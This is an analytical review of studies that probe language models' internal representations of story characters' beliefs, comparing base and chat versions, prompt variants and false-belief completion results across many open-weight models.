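The workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, reports that tuning improves accuracy on the protagonist label by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and up to 26 points in Pythia-6.9B. Comparing the best layer of each Llama-2-7B version gives a smaller gain of 20 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but "up to" probably refers to the layer where the two versions' accuracies differ most.

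Accuracy can rise at one layer without the best accuracy rising. If tuning moved a computation a few layers earlier, accuracy at those layers would jump while the best accuracy stayed the same. The base model's accuracy at the layer also matters. Llama-2-7B-chat reaches about 82% at its best layer, so a 29-point gain must start from 53% or less. Pythia-6.9B-chat is about as accurate as Pythia-12B, which reaches about 60%, so a 26-point gain must start from about 34% or less.

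The 26-point rise from 34% to 60% overstates the extra information about the character, because 34% is well below chance on balanced labels. Much of the rise could come from the probe no longer learning a rule that fails on the test examples. Measured from 50%, the Pythia gain is about 10 points at most. The curve fitted to the Pythia base models puts the 6.9B model's best accuracy at roughly 55%, so the gain between best layers may be only about 5 points. The Pythia probes also failed the selectivity check. The Llama-2 gain is therefore much better evidence, even though the two headline figures are similar. Outsiders can't easily recompute either figure, because the code page that Bortoletto and colleagues last updated in August 2025 has no code yet.

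Llama-2-7B-chat also beats the base version of Llama-2-13B by about 10 points. Interpolating between the 13B and 70B base models suggests that a base model would need about 40 billion parameters to match the 7B chat model. The smaller Pythia model, once tuned, only matches a base model nearly twice its size.

At 70B the gain is only 5 points, measured with a single random seed. If a fifth of the 800 examples were used for testing, 5 points corresponds to eight examples.

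### What the pairs can and can't attribute

Each pair shows the effect of everything that happened after pretraining. Let A be the best probe accuracy at each stage. For the Llama-2 chat models, which went through SFT and then RLHF, the total gain has two parts:

A(chat) − A(base) = [A(SFT) − A(base)] + [A(chat) − A(SFT)]

The base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differ by 20 points, but the separate contributions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training are unknown because Meta did not release a checkpoint from after SFT alone. The Pythia pair, which differs only by SFT, shows the contribution of SFT for a different base model.

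The 3-point difference between Llama-2's gain (29 points) and Pythia's (26 points) doesn't measure the effect of RLHF, because Llama-2 also had nearly seven times as much pretraining text, different instruction data and a base version with higher accuracy. RLHF could have contributed most of the Llama-2 gain or none of it, or it could have lowered accuracy by less than SFT raised it. The Pythia result does suggest that some gain is possible without preference training, if a gain that starts below chance counts.

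The pairs also don't show which part of the tuning data matters. Bortoletto and colleagues cite research linking children's development of theory of mind to social communication, and suggest that instruction tuning and RLHF may induce something similar. Testing this would require tuning one copy of a base model on conversations and another on an equal amount of, say, programming exercises. Both copies would learn to follow instructions, but only the first would get much practice with people's points of view. Pythia's public pretraining text can't contain BigToM, but there is a small risk that the separate mixture of instruction datasets used to tune the model does.

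### An experiment to isolate preference training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studies a different question, but its design would suit this one. It compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and SFT followed by both in either order. The paper's stated reason for using several paths is that each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits.

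For beliefs, researchers could put one base model through SFT, make several copies, and continue training them in different ways:

- with preference training
- with more SFT, for the same number of steps
- with preference training in which the preferred and rejected responses are swapped at random

They would then fit new probes to every copy, using the same stories and keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the split. They would repeat the tuning with several seeds. The difference between the first two copies would measure the effect of preference training beyond that of extra training. The copy with random swaps would show whether it matters which responses people prefer.

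A study of decodability could also train another copy of the base model with DPO directly, skipping SFT. The study of value preferences always starts with SFT because its models must learn to give an option number, but a probe works without an answer from the model.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It probes four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B for information the model must track in its context. Probe accuracy rises from 78.7% to 95.3% with SFT, then stays level through DPO and RLVR. If the decodability of characters' beliefs followed the same pattern, most of the Llama-2 gain would come from SFT. But the task isn't about characters, and accuracy of 95.3% leaves little room for improvement in later stages. The paper also describes its comparisons as observational and does not claim to isolate the effect of any training objective.

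### Setting the answers beside the probes

Better decodability does not always go with better answers. The table below shows accuracy for the base and chat versions of Llama-2 on Forward Belief, without steering. The probe accuracies are approximate, read from the paper's plot. "Average answer" is the mean of the true-belief and false-belief scores, which is easier to compare with probe accuracy because chance is 50% for both measures.

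| Size | Probe, base → chat | Average answer, base → chat | Both versions right, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62% → 82% | 44% → 56% | 44% → 55% |
| 13B | 72% → 83% | 48% → 70% | 35% → 47% |
| 70B | 87% → 92% | 89% → 72% | 78% → 56% |

At 70B, the base model's answers are about as accurate as its probe, while the chat version's are 20 points less accurate than its probe. The fall in the last column, from 78% to 56%, is too large to be chance, since it would be more than three standard errors even with only 100 pairs of stories.

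The share of stories with each pattern of answers can be calculated from the published scores by subtraction. In Noor's story, a model that is right only in the true-belief version must have answered "almond milk" both times, and one that is right only in the false-belief version must have answered "oat milk" both times. A model that is wrong in both versions must have answered "oat milk" when she saw the swap and "almond milk" when she didn't.

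| Llama-2 model | Both right | New state both times | Old state both times | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 7B-chat | 55% | 1% | 1% | 43% |
| 13B | 35% | 17% | 9% | 39% |
| 13B-chat | 47% | 37% | 9% | 7% |
| 70B | 78% | 12% | 9% | 1% |
| 70B-chat | 56% | 13% | 19% | 12% |

Each of the two 7B models probably picks the same letter every time, but a different letter from the other model. The rise from 44% to 55% is therefore probably not an improvement, even though probe accuracy rises most at this size.

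At 13B, tuning seems to make the answers depend more on the story. The reversed pattern falls by 32 points, but "both right" rises by only 12. The other 20 points shift to answering with the new state both times, which is the classic error of reporting the actual state of the world.

The 22-point drop at 70B has a different pattern. Reversed answers account for 11 points, answering with the old state both times for 10, and answering with the new state both times for only one, so tuning did not simply make the model report reality. Nor did it make the 70B model worse at belief questions in general. On BigToM's other two tasks, the chat model gets both versions of a story right more often than the base model does, in 52% of stories instead of 48% on Forward Action and 52% instead of 32% on Backward Belief.

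Pythia-6.9B's score falls from 44% for the base model to 28% for the chat model, but neither model's answers depend on the story. The base model's scores again match those of a model that always picks the same letter. The chat model is right in 55% of true-belief stories and 54% of false-belief ones. If its answers to the two kinds of story were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time, which is close to its actual score.

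### How answers can get worse while decodability doesn't

The two measurements use different prompts. The probe gets the activations after a complete statement of what Noor believes. To answer the question, the model has to work out her belief, find the matching option and favour its letter. Tuning can disturb the later steps without affecting what the probe measures.

The researchers also fit a new probe to each model, but they don't adjust the model's own answers in this way. Suppose a model picks option (a) whenever m + c is above zero, where m depends on the story and c is a constant preference for one letter. If tuning makes c larger, the model gives more wrong answers even though m is as informative as before. A probe has its own constant, which training sets to the best value, so a constant shift doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy. If tuning changes the direction that represents the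 belief, a new probe will find the new direction, but the model's later layers may not respond to it as well.

The test format may also put the chat models at a disadvantage. The prompt asks for a letter followed by the option's text, and Bortoletto and colleagues score the options by the probability the model assigns them. The example prompt they print lacks the markers that normally surround a user's turn in Llama-2's chat format. Llama-2-70B-chat might have answered better with those markers and the freedom to write a full reply, but the paper reports no test of this.

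An intervention gives some evidence that the information is still there. In contrastive activation addition, researchers take the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect completions and add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model answers. This raises the share of stories with both versions right as follows:

| Size | Base, unsteered → steered | Chat, unsteered → steered |
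|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44% → 54% | 55% → 57% |
| 13B | 35% → 66% | 47% → 91% |
| 70B | 78% → 95% | 56% → 89% |

The added vector is the same for every story, so it contains no information about whether Noor saw the swap. With the vector added, Llama-2-70B-chat gets both versions right in 89% of stories, so its activations must already distinguish them, and the vector must help the model use that distinction to answer. Its poor score without steering is therefore mostly a failure to use information it already has. The exact figures are probably too high, because the best layer and strength differ between columns of the paper's results, which suggests that the researchers chose them separately for each score.

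Llama-2-7B-chat is the exception. Its probe accuracy is nearly the same as the 13B chat model's, but steering barely improves its score on both versions together, which stays close to the score from always picking the same letter. Either models with similar decodability, here about 82%, may differ greatly in how well they can use the information, or the probes in the two models pick up on different things.

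Recall and probe accuracy can also diverge during a single training run. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a 7B OLMo 3 model's recall of information in its context fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, while the accuracy of newly fitted probes showed no clear trend. The paper cautions that the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

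### Explanations for the gain

The simplest explanation for the Llama-2 gains is that tuned models track beliefs better, and the 7B and 13B results strongly support it. A linear probe can reach at most 75% using what the statement names and what the character saw as separate facts. The base models stay below that limit, while the chat versions reach 82% and 83%. Tuning seems to have made the combination of the two facts easier to decode linearly.

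This could still be a change in how the models represent characters' beliefs, in which case a nonlinear probe might do equally well on the base and chat models. Memorised statements may also exaggerate the gain if the data split put different versions of the same story in the training and test sets, because a small increase in a weak signal could then produce a large increase in measured accuracy.

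Tuned models might instead be more likely to evaluate a statement once it is complete. A base model that has just processed "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" only has to predict the next text, which may not depend on whether the sentence is correct. Instruction data often include questions about whether something is right, so tuning could lead a model to compute this at the last token, where the probe is applied.

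The oracle results are evidence against the broadest version of this idea, that models learn to compare statements with the story only through tuning. If that were true, the oracle label would be hard to decode from base models too, but it is easy to decode even from the smallest ones. Consistent with this, Du (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction representing the truthfulness of factual statements is very similar before and after post-training.

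A narrower version of this explanation remains possible, however. With the wording "Noor believes…", only the protagonist label depends on whether the whole sentence is true. A stronger tendency to judge whole sentences would therefore raise accuracy on the protagonist label but not on the oracle label, which matches the data. Accuracy on the oracle label also has no room to rise, and memorised statements may inflate it.

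Prompting the base model to judge the statement could separate the habit from better tracking, for example by adding "Is this true or false?" and probing at the end of the question. If the gap between base and chat models closed, the habit would be the better explanation. Another test could use sentences with the same structure but no mind involved, such as "The label on the pitcher says oat milk", in stories where someone does or doesn't update the label. If tuning improved decoding just as much for these sentences, it would be improving something more general than belief tracking.

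Chat models could also gain from familiarity with the format. The probing prompt has a "Story:" line and a "Belief:" line, a layout that resembles instruction data more than ordinary prose. Format has a large effect on answers to harder questions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* includes a test in which Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B is right 9% of the time as a base model and 94% after instruction tuning. But the 7B and 14B base models can reach nearly perfect scores when the prompt provides a scaffold for the answer, so most of that gap doesn't come from a missing ability.

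Whether the same holds for probes is an open question. Researchers could test this by putting a few worked examples before each story and probing the base model again. The format explanation is somewhat less likely because the prompt has none of the chat markers that the tuned models were trained on, and because the oracle label is easy to decode from base models with the same layout. Unfamiliar formatting would have to make it harder to decode what Noor saw but not what is in the pitcher. That is possible, since the protagonist label takes more steps to compute.

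The gain at 70B is small partly because the base model already scores 87%, which leaves only 13 points to gain. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, tuning removes about 53% at 7B, 40% at 13B and 38% at 70B. The fall in the gain from 11.2 points at 13B to 5.0 at 70B is therefore about what one would expect if tuning had the same effect at both sizes. The ceiling can't explain the fall from 20.0 points at 7B to 11.2 at 13B, because the 13B base model is far from 100%. Tuning may do less for models that already combine the two facts fairly well, but with one seed per model, the difference between 53% and 40% is not reliable.

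### Applying a base model's probe to its chat version

Researchers could narrow down the explanations by training a belief probe on the base model and applying it, unchanged, to the chat version's activations. If it did about as well as a probe trained on the chat version, tuning would have strengthened a direction that already existed after pretraining. If its accuracy fell to chance while the chat-trained probe reached 82%, tuning would have moved the information to a different direction or created a new one. Adjusting only the base-trained probe's constant would show whether a simple shift in the activations caused the drop.

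The reverse test, which applies a probe trained on the chat version to the base model, is just as useful. If that probe scored higher than the 62% reached by the base model's own probe, it would mean that the base model already contained the information and that its own probe had failed to find the right direction among thousands of dimensions.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare how well characters' beliefs can be decoded from base and chat versions of the same model. The closest match, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), applies probes trained on base models to their instruction-tuned versions. It uses them to decode answers that the tuned models refuse to give, such as the attributes they associate with different occupations, and finds that tuning does not erase the base model's representations. A character's belief is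 a harder case because the model has to work it out anew from each story.

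## Four changes to the prompt and their effect on probe accuracy

The comparisons between model sizes and between base and chat versions rest on a single prompt. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore repeated the probing in all twelve models with four altered prompts. They reasoned that a robust representation of a character's belief should change little when the prompt is altered. Accuracy on the protagonist label generally fell with three of the prompts and rose with the other, while accuracy on the oracle label stayed high. They concluded that models' representations of other people's beliefs are "brittle". *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats the finding and adds that the representations are sensitive even to variations that should not matter.

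### The original prompt and the variants

The original prompt gives Noor's whole story on a "Story:" line and the test statement on a "Belief:" line. In the sample in the paper's appendix, Noor does not see the swap and the statement is "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", so the protagonist label is "true". The variants change this prompt as follows.

| Variant | Change to the prompt | Expected effect | Actual effect on protagonist accuracy |
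|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens between "Belief:" and the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A second "Belief:" line with a statement from another story, "The water valve is closed." | Lower | Lower in all models |
| Time Specification | "In the end," before the statement | Higher | No gain, generally lower |
| Initial Belief | A sentence before the swap, saying that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk | Higher | Higher |

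The paper shows the results only as curves over each model's layers. Its text gives a figure only for the oracle label, whose accuracy falls slightly, to about 95%, with the Misleading prompt. For the protagonist label, the text gives only the direction of each effect. The Misleading prompt lowers accuracy in every model, so neither 70 billion parameters nor RLHF prevents a drop. The text does not compare the size of the drops between small and large models, or between base and chat versions.

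The Pythia models show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret because their accuracies are low, and often below chance, even with the original prompt.

### Retrained and transferred probes

A drop in accuracy can mean different things depending on how the researchers obtained the probe. They can fit a new probe to the activations from each altered prompt (a retrained probe), or they can apply the probe from the original prompt unchanged (a transferred probe). Suppose that an altered prompt adds the same vector c to every activation. The original probe's score then becomes

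v · (x + c) + b = (v · x + b) + v · c

If v · c is large and positive, the original probe predicts "true" for every example and scores 50% on balanced labels, even though the activations separate the two classes as well as before. A retrained probe can regain the old accuracy by changing only its constant, to b − v · c. Other changes also affect the original and retrained probes differently.

| What the altered prompt does to the activations | Retrained probe | Transferred probe |
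|---|---|---|
| Shifts them all by the same amount | No change | Can fall to 50% |
| Turns the direction that separates the classes | No change | Falls, even below 50% if the direction reverses |
| Makes the two classes overlap more | Falls | Usually falls |

Bortoletto and colleagues do not specify whether they trained new probes for the changed prompts or reused the old ones, and their code page has no code that could show which they did. The workshop version, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, describes the test as repeating the probing experiments with different prompts, which suggests retraining. Neither version mentions applying an old probe to a new prompt.

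The 95% accuracy on the oracle label is better evidence of retraining. In the sample Misleading prompt, the irrelevant statement comes last, so the last token, where the researchers record the activations, belongs to the sentence about the water valve. A probe fitted at the end of statements about Noor's milk would probably respond to information about the valve and score close to 50% on the milk. A retrained probe could learn where the activations hold information about the earlier statement. If the experiments used the same order as the sample, the researchers almost certainly retrained the probes.

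In that case, a shift in the belief direction can't explain the drops in accuracy. But the experiment then doesn't show whether a probe fitted to one prompt works on another, which anyone would need to know before using a belief probe outside the dataset it was trained on. Reporting the accuracy of both a refitted probe and the original probe on each variant would answer this with almost no extra computation, because applying an existing probe requires no training.

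A retrained probe can also lose accuracy because it has too few training examples for its number of weights. If a change to the prompt adds variation unrelated to the label, the probe will fit some of that variation and do worse on new examples. With enough data, a linear probe could still separate the labels as well as before.

### The irrelevant statement and the random tokens

The drop in accuracy with the Misleading prompt is very weak evidence about how stable the representation of Noor's belief is. In Llama-2 and Pythia, each token position receives information only from earlier positions, so text after "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk" can't change any activation within that statement. A probe at the statement's last token would have exactly the same accuracy as with the original prompt.

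The probe's accuracy falls because its position has moved. After the sentence about the valve, the activations hold less linearly decodable information about whether an earlier statement was true for Noor. There is no obvious reason for them to hold much, since that information does little to help predict the next words. The variant measures how far a model carries a judgement forward rather than brittleness.

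The variant's name also doesn't fit, because the extra statement isn't misleading about Noor or the milk. Bortoletto and colleagues relate the drop to earlier work in which instruction-tuned models were sensitive to misleading prompts. But a misleading instruction tells a model to do the wrong task, whereas the sentence about the valve only adds a topic. Putting the irrelevant statement before Noor's would test distraction more fairly, because the last token would then be the same as in the original prompt.

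The random tokens come before the statement, so they can affect how the model processes it. This variant is the best candidate for a change that should not matter, because the tokens are meaningless and a human reader would skip them. But the prompt is no longer normal text. In the paper's sample, the tokens include Korean and Chinese characters, "countries" and "gminy". The last token is "bef", which could be the start of "before" and so make the statement look like part of a damaged sentence.

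The paper does not specify whether every prompt got the same ten tokens. If they differed, they would add irrelevant variation that a probe with too few examples overfits, and using the same tokens in every prompt would remove it. Testing ten tokens of sensible filler, such as a remark about the weather, would show whether the drop in accuracy comes from the nonsense or just from the extra distance between the story and the statement.

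### Adding "In the end"

Bortoletto and colleagues included the Time Specification prompt because a statement can be true at the beginning of a story and false at the end, or vice versa. Their example has the labels wrong. They write that if Noor does not see the swap, she ends up believing that the pitcher contains almond milk, but she would still believe that it contains oat milk. The paper's illustration of the dataset labels this case correctly, so the mistake probably affects only the explanation, not the experiment.

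With the correct labels, the time matters only when Noor sees the swap.

| Story | Statement: Noor believes the pitcher contains… | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | false | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | true | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | true | true |

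A model that took the statement to be about the beginning would therefore be wrong in both rows of the true-belief story and right in both rows of the false-belief story. If this mistake were common with the original prompt, accuracy on the protagonist label would be lower for true-belief stories than for false-belief stories, but the paper does not report accuracy separately for the two kinds. Adding "in the end" may have failed to help because the models rarely made this mistake.

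High accuracy on the oracle label can't show how the models interpret the time, because in all four rows the oracle label for the beginning of a story is the opposite of the one for the end. A probe could learn either label equally well by reversing its direction.

It is less clear why accuracy would fall. "In the end" may suggest a change of mind, which is natural if Noor first believed one thing and then another, but slightly odd if she thought the milk was oat milk all along. A reader could infer that she eventually found out about the swap. The phrase is therefore close to neutral in true-belief stories and less so in false-belief stories. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of story would show whether this accounts for the drop.

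### Stating the initial belief

The Initial Belief prompt adds the sentence from the belief slot in BigToM's template. The original prompt omits this sentence, so the model has to infer Noor's initial belief from the fact that she filled the pitcher with oat milk. With the sentence included, the model only has to work out whether the swap changed her belief.

The probe could not gain accuracy just by detecting that the statement about oat milk now nearly repeats a sentence in the story. That sentence is the same whether or not Noor sees the swap, so a rule that calls the repeated statement true would be right in false-belief stories, wrong in true-belief stories and right 50% of the time overall. A linear probe that used both repetition and whether Noor saw the swap could not exceed 75% unless the model itself had combined them. The gain is therefore some evidence that stating the belief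 helps the model compute what Noor believes at the end.

The sentence could help by supplying a step that the model might otherwise get wrong, or by signaling that the story is about what someone believes. A sentence about an unrelated belief, such as what the customer thinks about the café's opening hours, would give the same signal without supplying the step. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would not depend on the content of Noor's belief.

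This variant could also help explain the effect of tuning. If tuning mainly made models better at inferring the initial belief from the character's actions, then stating that belief should narrow the gap between base and chat models by helping base models much more. If the gap stayed the same, tuning would more likely have improved the later step, in which the model combines the belief with what the character saw. Bortoletto and colleagues have the data for this comparison but do not report it in the text.

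### Why the oracle label looks robust

Changing the prompt affects probe accuracy less for the oracle label than for the protagonist label, partly because oracle accuracy starts near 100%. At that level, most examples lie far from the probe's boundary and stay on the correct side even if they move towards it. Protagonist accuracy is 80%, so many examples lie close to the boundary, where a small movement causes errors.

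A simple model makes the difference concrete. Suppose that the probe's scores for each class follow a normal distribution and that the average score is m standard deviations from the boundary. The accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ(m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the oracle label starts at 99.5%, m is about 2.58. A fall to 95% reduces m to about 1.64, a loss of 36%. The same proportional loss would take a protagonist accuracy of 82%, the best value for Llama-2-7B-chat, down to 72%.

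The oracle label would have lost 4.5 points and the protagonist label 10, although the prompt had weakened both signals equally. Oracle errors would have increased tenfold, so the smaller drop would hardly show that the oracle label is robust. The 99.5% starting value is an assumption, since the paper says only that accuracy quickly approaches 100%, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. To compare the two labels fairly, researchers could report m or use harder oracle questions that start at around 80%.

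### Whether "brittle" is the right word

Bortoletto and colleagues describe all four variants as keeping the meaning of the original prompt. That is fair for the random tokens and reasonable for "In the end", but not for the Initial Belief prompt, which adds a fact about Noor, or the Misleading prompt, where the probe reads a different sentence. Their criterion, that robust representations should barely change under any of the variants, also conflicts with their expectations. By that criterion, the improvement with the Initial Belief prompt is also evidence of brittleness, even though a human reader would find the story easier with the belief stated too.

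The abstract of the workshop version calls the representations "sensitive to prompt variations", which is closer to what the experiment found than "brittle" is. "Brittle" implies that slight changes cause large drops in accuracy. To justify the word, the paper would need to show such drops from changes that affect neither the prompt's meaning nor the probe's position.

A paraphrase would be the most direct test, but none of the four prompts is one. A natural choice is the paper's other wording of the test statement, which omits "Noor believes". A paraphrase could also say "According to Noor, there is oat milk in the pitcher", or replace the label "Belief:" with "Statement:".

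The study is right to look at activations, because answers pass through further processing before they appear, so an unstable answer might come from a stable representation. Answers do change with the wording of the prompt. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested how nine models handle a user's false belief, using 18 expressions for believing and knowing, and found that the weakness reported by earlier work shrinks or disappears with some phrasings. Accuracy on false claims rose from 51% to 88% when the prompt told the models not to check facts, and fell when the prompt encouraged fact-checking. The models had apparently been judging the claim instead of reporting the belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found that the verb "thinks" in a story also makes models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character,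 even one who knows the truth.

This confusion about the task also affects probes, even though they avoid the problems of choosing an answer. If the wording leads a model to judge whether the pitcher really contains almond milk, the activations at the last token may reflect that judgement more strongly than what Noor believes. Accuracy on the protagonist label would then fall, even if the model could represent her belief well with a different wording.

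### Probes for truth under rewording and negation

Researchers have tested rewording more thoroughly for probes that predict whether a factual statement is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two methods for reading truth from activations generalised badly even to simple negations. A probe that classifies "Paris is the capital of France" as true should classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. If it fails, it has probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training sentences.

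Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether unstable internal representations of knowledge explain why language models are so sensitive to trivial changes in wording. They concluded that the representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, were more favourable. They applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Probes in large models separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence, measured partly by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate, but training on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subject areas.

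These results are compatible because a probe trained on one narrow kind of sentence can pick up features specific to that kind, while one trained on varied sentences has to find something they share. For characters' beliefs, this suggests training a single probe on all five prompts and testing it on a sixth. If Bortoletto and colleagues retrained their probes for each prompt, each probe had only one layout to learn from. All the stories also came from BigToM, where many sentences have the same structure.

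Negation would be especially useful for testing whether a probe decodes beliefs or only matches words. "Noor believes the pitcher contains no oat milk" mentions the same milk as the original statement but has the opposite label, so a probe that relied on whether the statement names the milk from the beginning of the story would mislabel it. Belief statements also allow a second kind of negation, "Noor does not believe the pitcher contains oat milk", which is true if she believes the opposite or has no opinion. BigToM's characters always have an opinion about the pitcher or its equivalent, so its stories can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes these two cases.

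Statements without a definite answer are also a problem for truth probes. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then measured how far its boundary shifted when they changed the definition of truth, which alters the statements' labels but not their wording. A similar test for beliefs could use "The water valve is closed", about which Noor's story gives no information. Researchers could label it as not true for Noor or leave it out of the training data, then check whether the boundary between her true and false beliefs moves.

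*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that "truth directions" are context sensitive, meaning that the text before a statement can affect where the statement falls along the direction. This sensitivity is a defect when an irrelevant sentence shifts a statement about the capital of France, but a probe needs it for statements about Noor's pitcher, because there the context determines the label. A belief probe should react to "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk" and not to ten random tokens, so a good test has to measure both reactions. The prompt experiment reports a drop in average accuracy, which can't distinguish a model that overreacts to noise from one that has stopped reacting to what Noor saw.

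## False-belief answers in 17 and 41 open-weight models

Two studies from 2026 cover far more models than the probing studies described so far. Both compare the probabilities a model gives to two possible next words at the end of a story, so they measure its answers and can't show what its activations contain. But they vary size and tuning across several model families, so they show whether the gains found in Llama-2's activations have a counterpart in the answers of newer models. They also measure how strongly the verb "thinks" pushes answers towards a false belief. This effect can make a model seem to track beliefs when it doesn't, or mask the tracking that it does.

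### The 192 passages

Both studies use stories based on 12 scenarios from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which compared people with GPT-3. In one scenario, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna later moves the book to the basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her and then goes to the kitchen, while in the false-belief version he goes to the kitchen first and misses the move. In both versions he comes back wanting to read, and the last sentence stops just before naming a place.

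That sentence has two forms. The explicit cue mentions a mental state ("Sean thinks the book is in the") and the implicit cue mentions only an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). The box is the start location and the basket is the end location. Every story mentions each location twice, and the researchers varied which one is mentioned first and which one last. With two versions of what Sean saw, two cues, two options for the first mention and two for the last, each scenario has 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. A model that always names the most recently mentioned location scores 50%.

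Completing a sentence suits base models and avoids the problem of BigToM's lettered options.

The stories were new in 2022, but later models could have been trained on them. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched the post-training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two families with public training data, and found none of the passages. They also checked the web data used in pretraining and found pages about the 2022 study but not the stories. Stories with the same plot as the Sally-Anne test are common, though, and a search for exact text can't rule out that the models were trained on some of those.

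### How log-odds become accuracy

For each passage, the researchers take the model's probability for each location as the next word and compute

log-odds = log₂( p(start) / p(end) )

Positive log-odds mean that the model gives the start location the higher probability. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* uses the same passages and scores a false-belief answer as correct if the log-odds are above zero and a true-belief answer as correct if they are zero or below.

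In an invented example, a model reads the false-belief version of Sean's story with the explicit cue and gives "box" a probability of 40% and "basket" 10%. The log-odds are log₂(4) = 2, so the answer is correct. In the true-belief version, the same model gives "box" 30% and "basket" 15%, so the log-odds are log₂(2) = 1. The model still favours the box, which is wrong because Sean watched the book go into the basket.

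This model's log-odds fell from 2 to 1, so what Sean saw affected its output. Its accuracy on the pair is still 50%, the same as if the story had no effect. Sensitivity (whether the log-odds differ systematically between true-belief and false-belief passages) is therefore a weaker requirement than accuracy.

Accuracy over the whole set has a simple form. Let F be the share of false-belief passages where the model favours the start location, and T the same share for true-belief passages. Half of the passages are of each kind, so

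accuracy = ½ + ½ (F − T)

If a general preference for the start location raises F and T by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change, but accuracy on false-belief passages alone, which is F, rises.

### Forty-one models and the human benchmark

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. For each model, they checked whether the character's knowledge affected the log-odds after controlling for the cue and the order of the locations. The effect was significant in 14 models (34%) after correction for multiple tests, and in all 14 the log-odds moved in the right direction.

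The other 27 models may also be sensitive, since a weak effect can easily miss statistical significance with only 12 scenarios and a correction for 41 tests. In a separate check, all seven larger models tested were sensitive, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, though correcting for seven tests is less strict than correcting for 41.

The most accurate models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B, which scored up to 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the 2022 study. The models averaged 56.4%, and people scored 82.7%. By the formula above, F − T was about 65 percentage points for people, 49 for the best models and 13 for the average model.

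The human accuracy figure depends on which participants are included. Of 1,156 people recruited online, the 2022 study kept 613. Most of the others had failed a check consisting of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. With the people who failed this check included, accuracy was 73.1% among those who named one of the two locations, slightly below GPT-3's. Three quarters of the wrong check answers named neither location, so many of the excluded people were clearly not paying attention, and 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers. But the comparison with models isn't quite even, because the check also removes people who lost track of the object, while the 2026 study describes no such filter for its models. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on only 86% of items.

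Trott and colleagues then regressed accuracy on parameter count, number of training tokens and instruction tuning across the 41 models. Together, these factors explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, but only parameter count was statistically significant. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. This broadly agrees with the probing results on size, where probes predicted the protagonist label more accurately in larger base models of the same family.

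The trend with size is less consistent among the larger models. OLMo 2 13B outscored OLMo 2 32B, and the best of the seven larger models, Llama 3 70B Instruct, reached 73.4%. None of the sampled models is a current frontier system, so the gap between their scores and people's is weak evidence about frontier systems.

The regression found no significant effect of instruction tuning, but it could have missed a real effect of a few points. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, so the 20 base models averaged about 53%. That 6-point gap partly reflects which models are in each group. All the Pythia models are base models, and they were trained on much less text than the others. With only 41 averages, the regression can't separate the effect of tuning from these differences well.

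The sentence-completion format might also put tuned models at a disadvantage, because they have learned to answer users. The researchers retested the 21 tuned models using each model's own chat format and a direct question, such as where David thinks the wine is. They began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the" and compared the two locations as before. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but significant gain, but the best models did not improve. The unfamiliar format therefore explains only a little of the missing benefit from tuning, at least when the model has to answer in the next word.

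### What "thinks" does to the answers

In the 2022 study, GPT-3 tended towards the start location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards the end location after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Since the book is at the end location, "thinks" made GPT-3 more likely to attribute a false belief to Sean, whether or not he had watched the move.

The 2026 study found the same effect in most of its models and in people. It fitted a regression to each model's choices between the two locations. A negative coefficient means that the start location was less likely to be chosen after the implicit cue than after "thinks". The average coefficient across models was −1.6 and the median was −1.08. For people it was −1.02, so the odds of naming the start location were about a third as high after the implicit cue as after "thinks". The effect was stronger in larger models.

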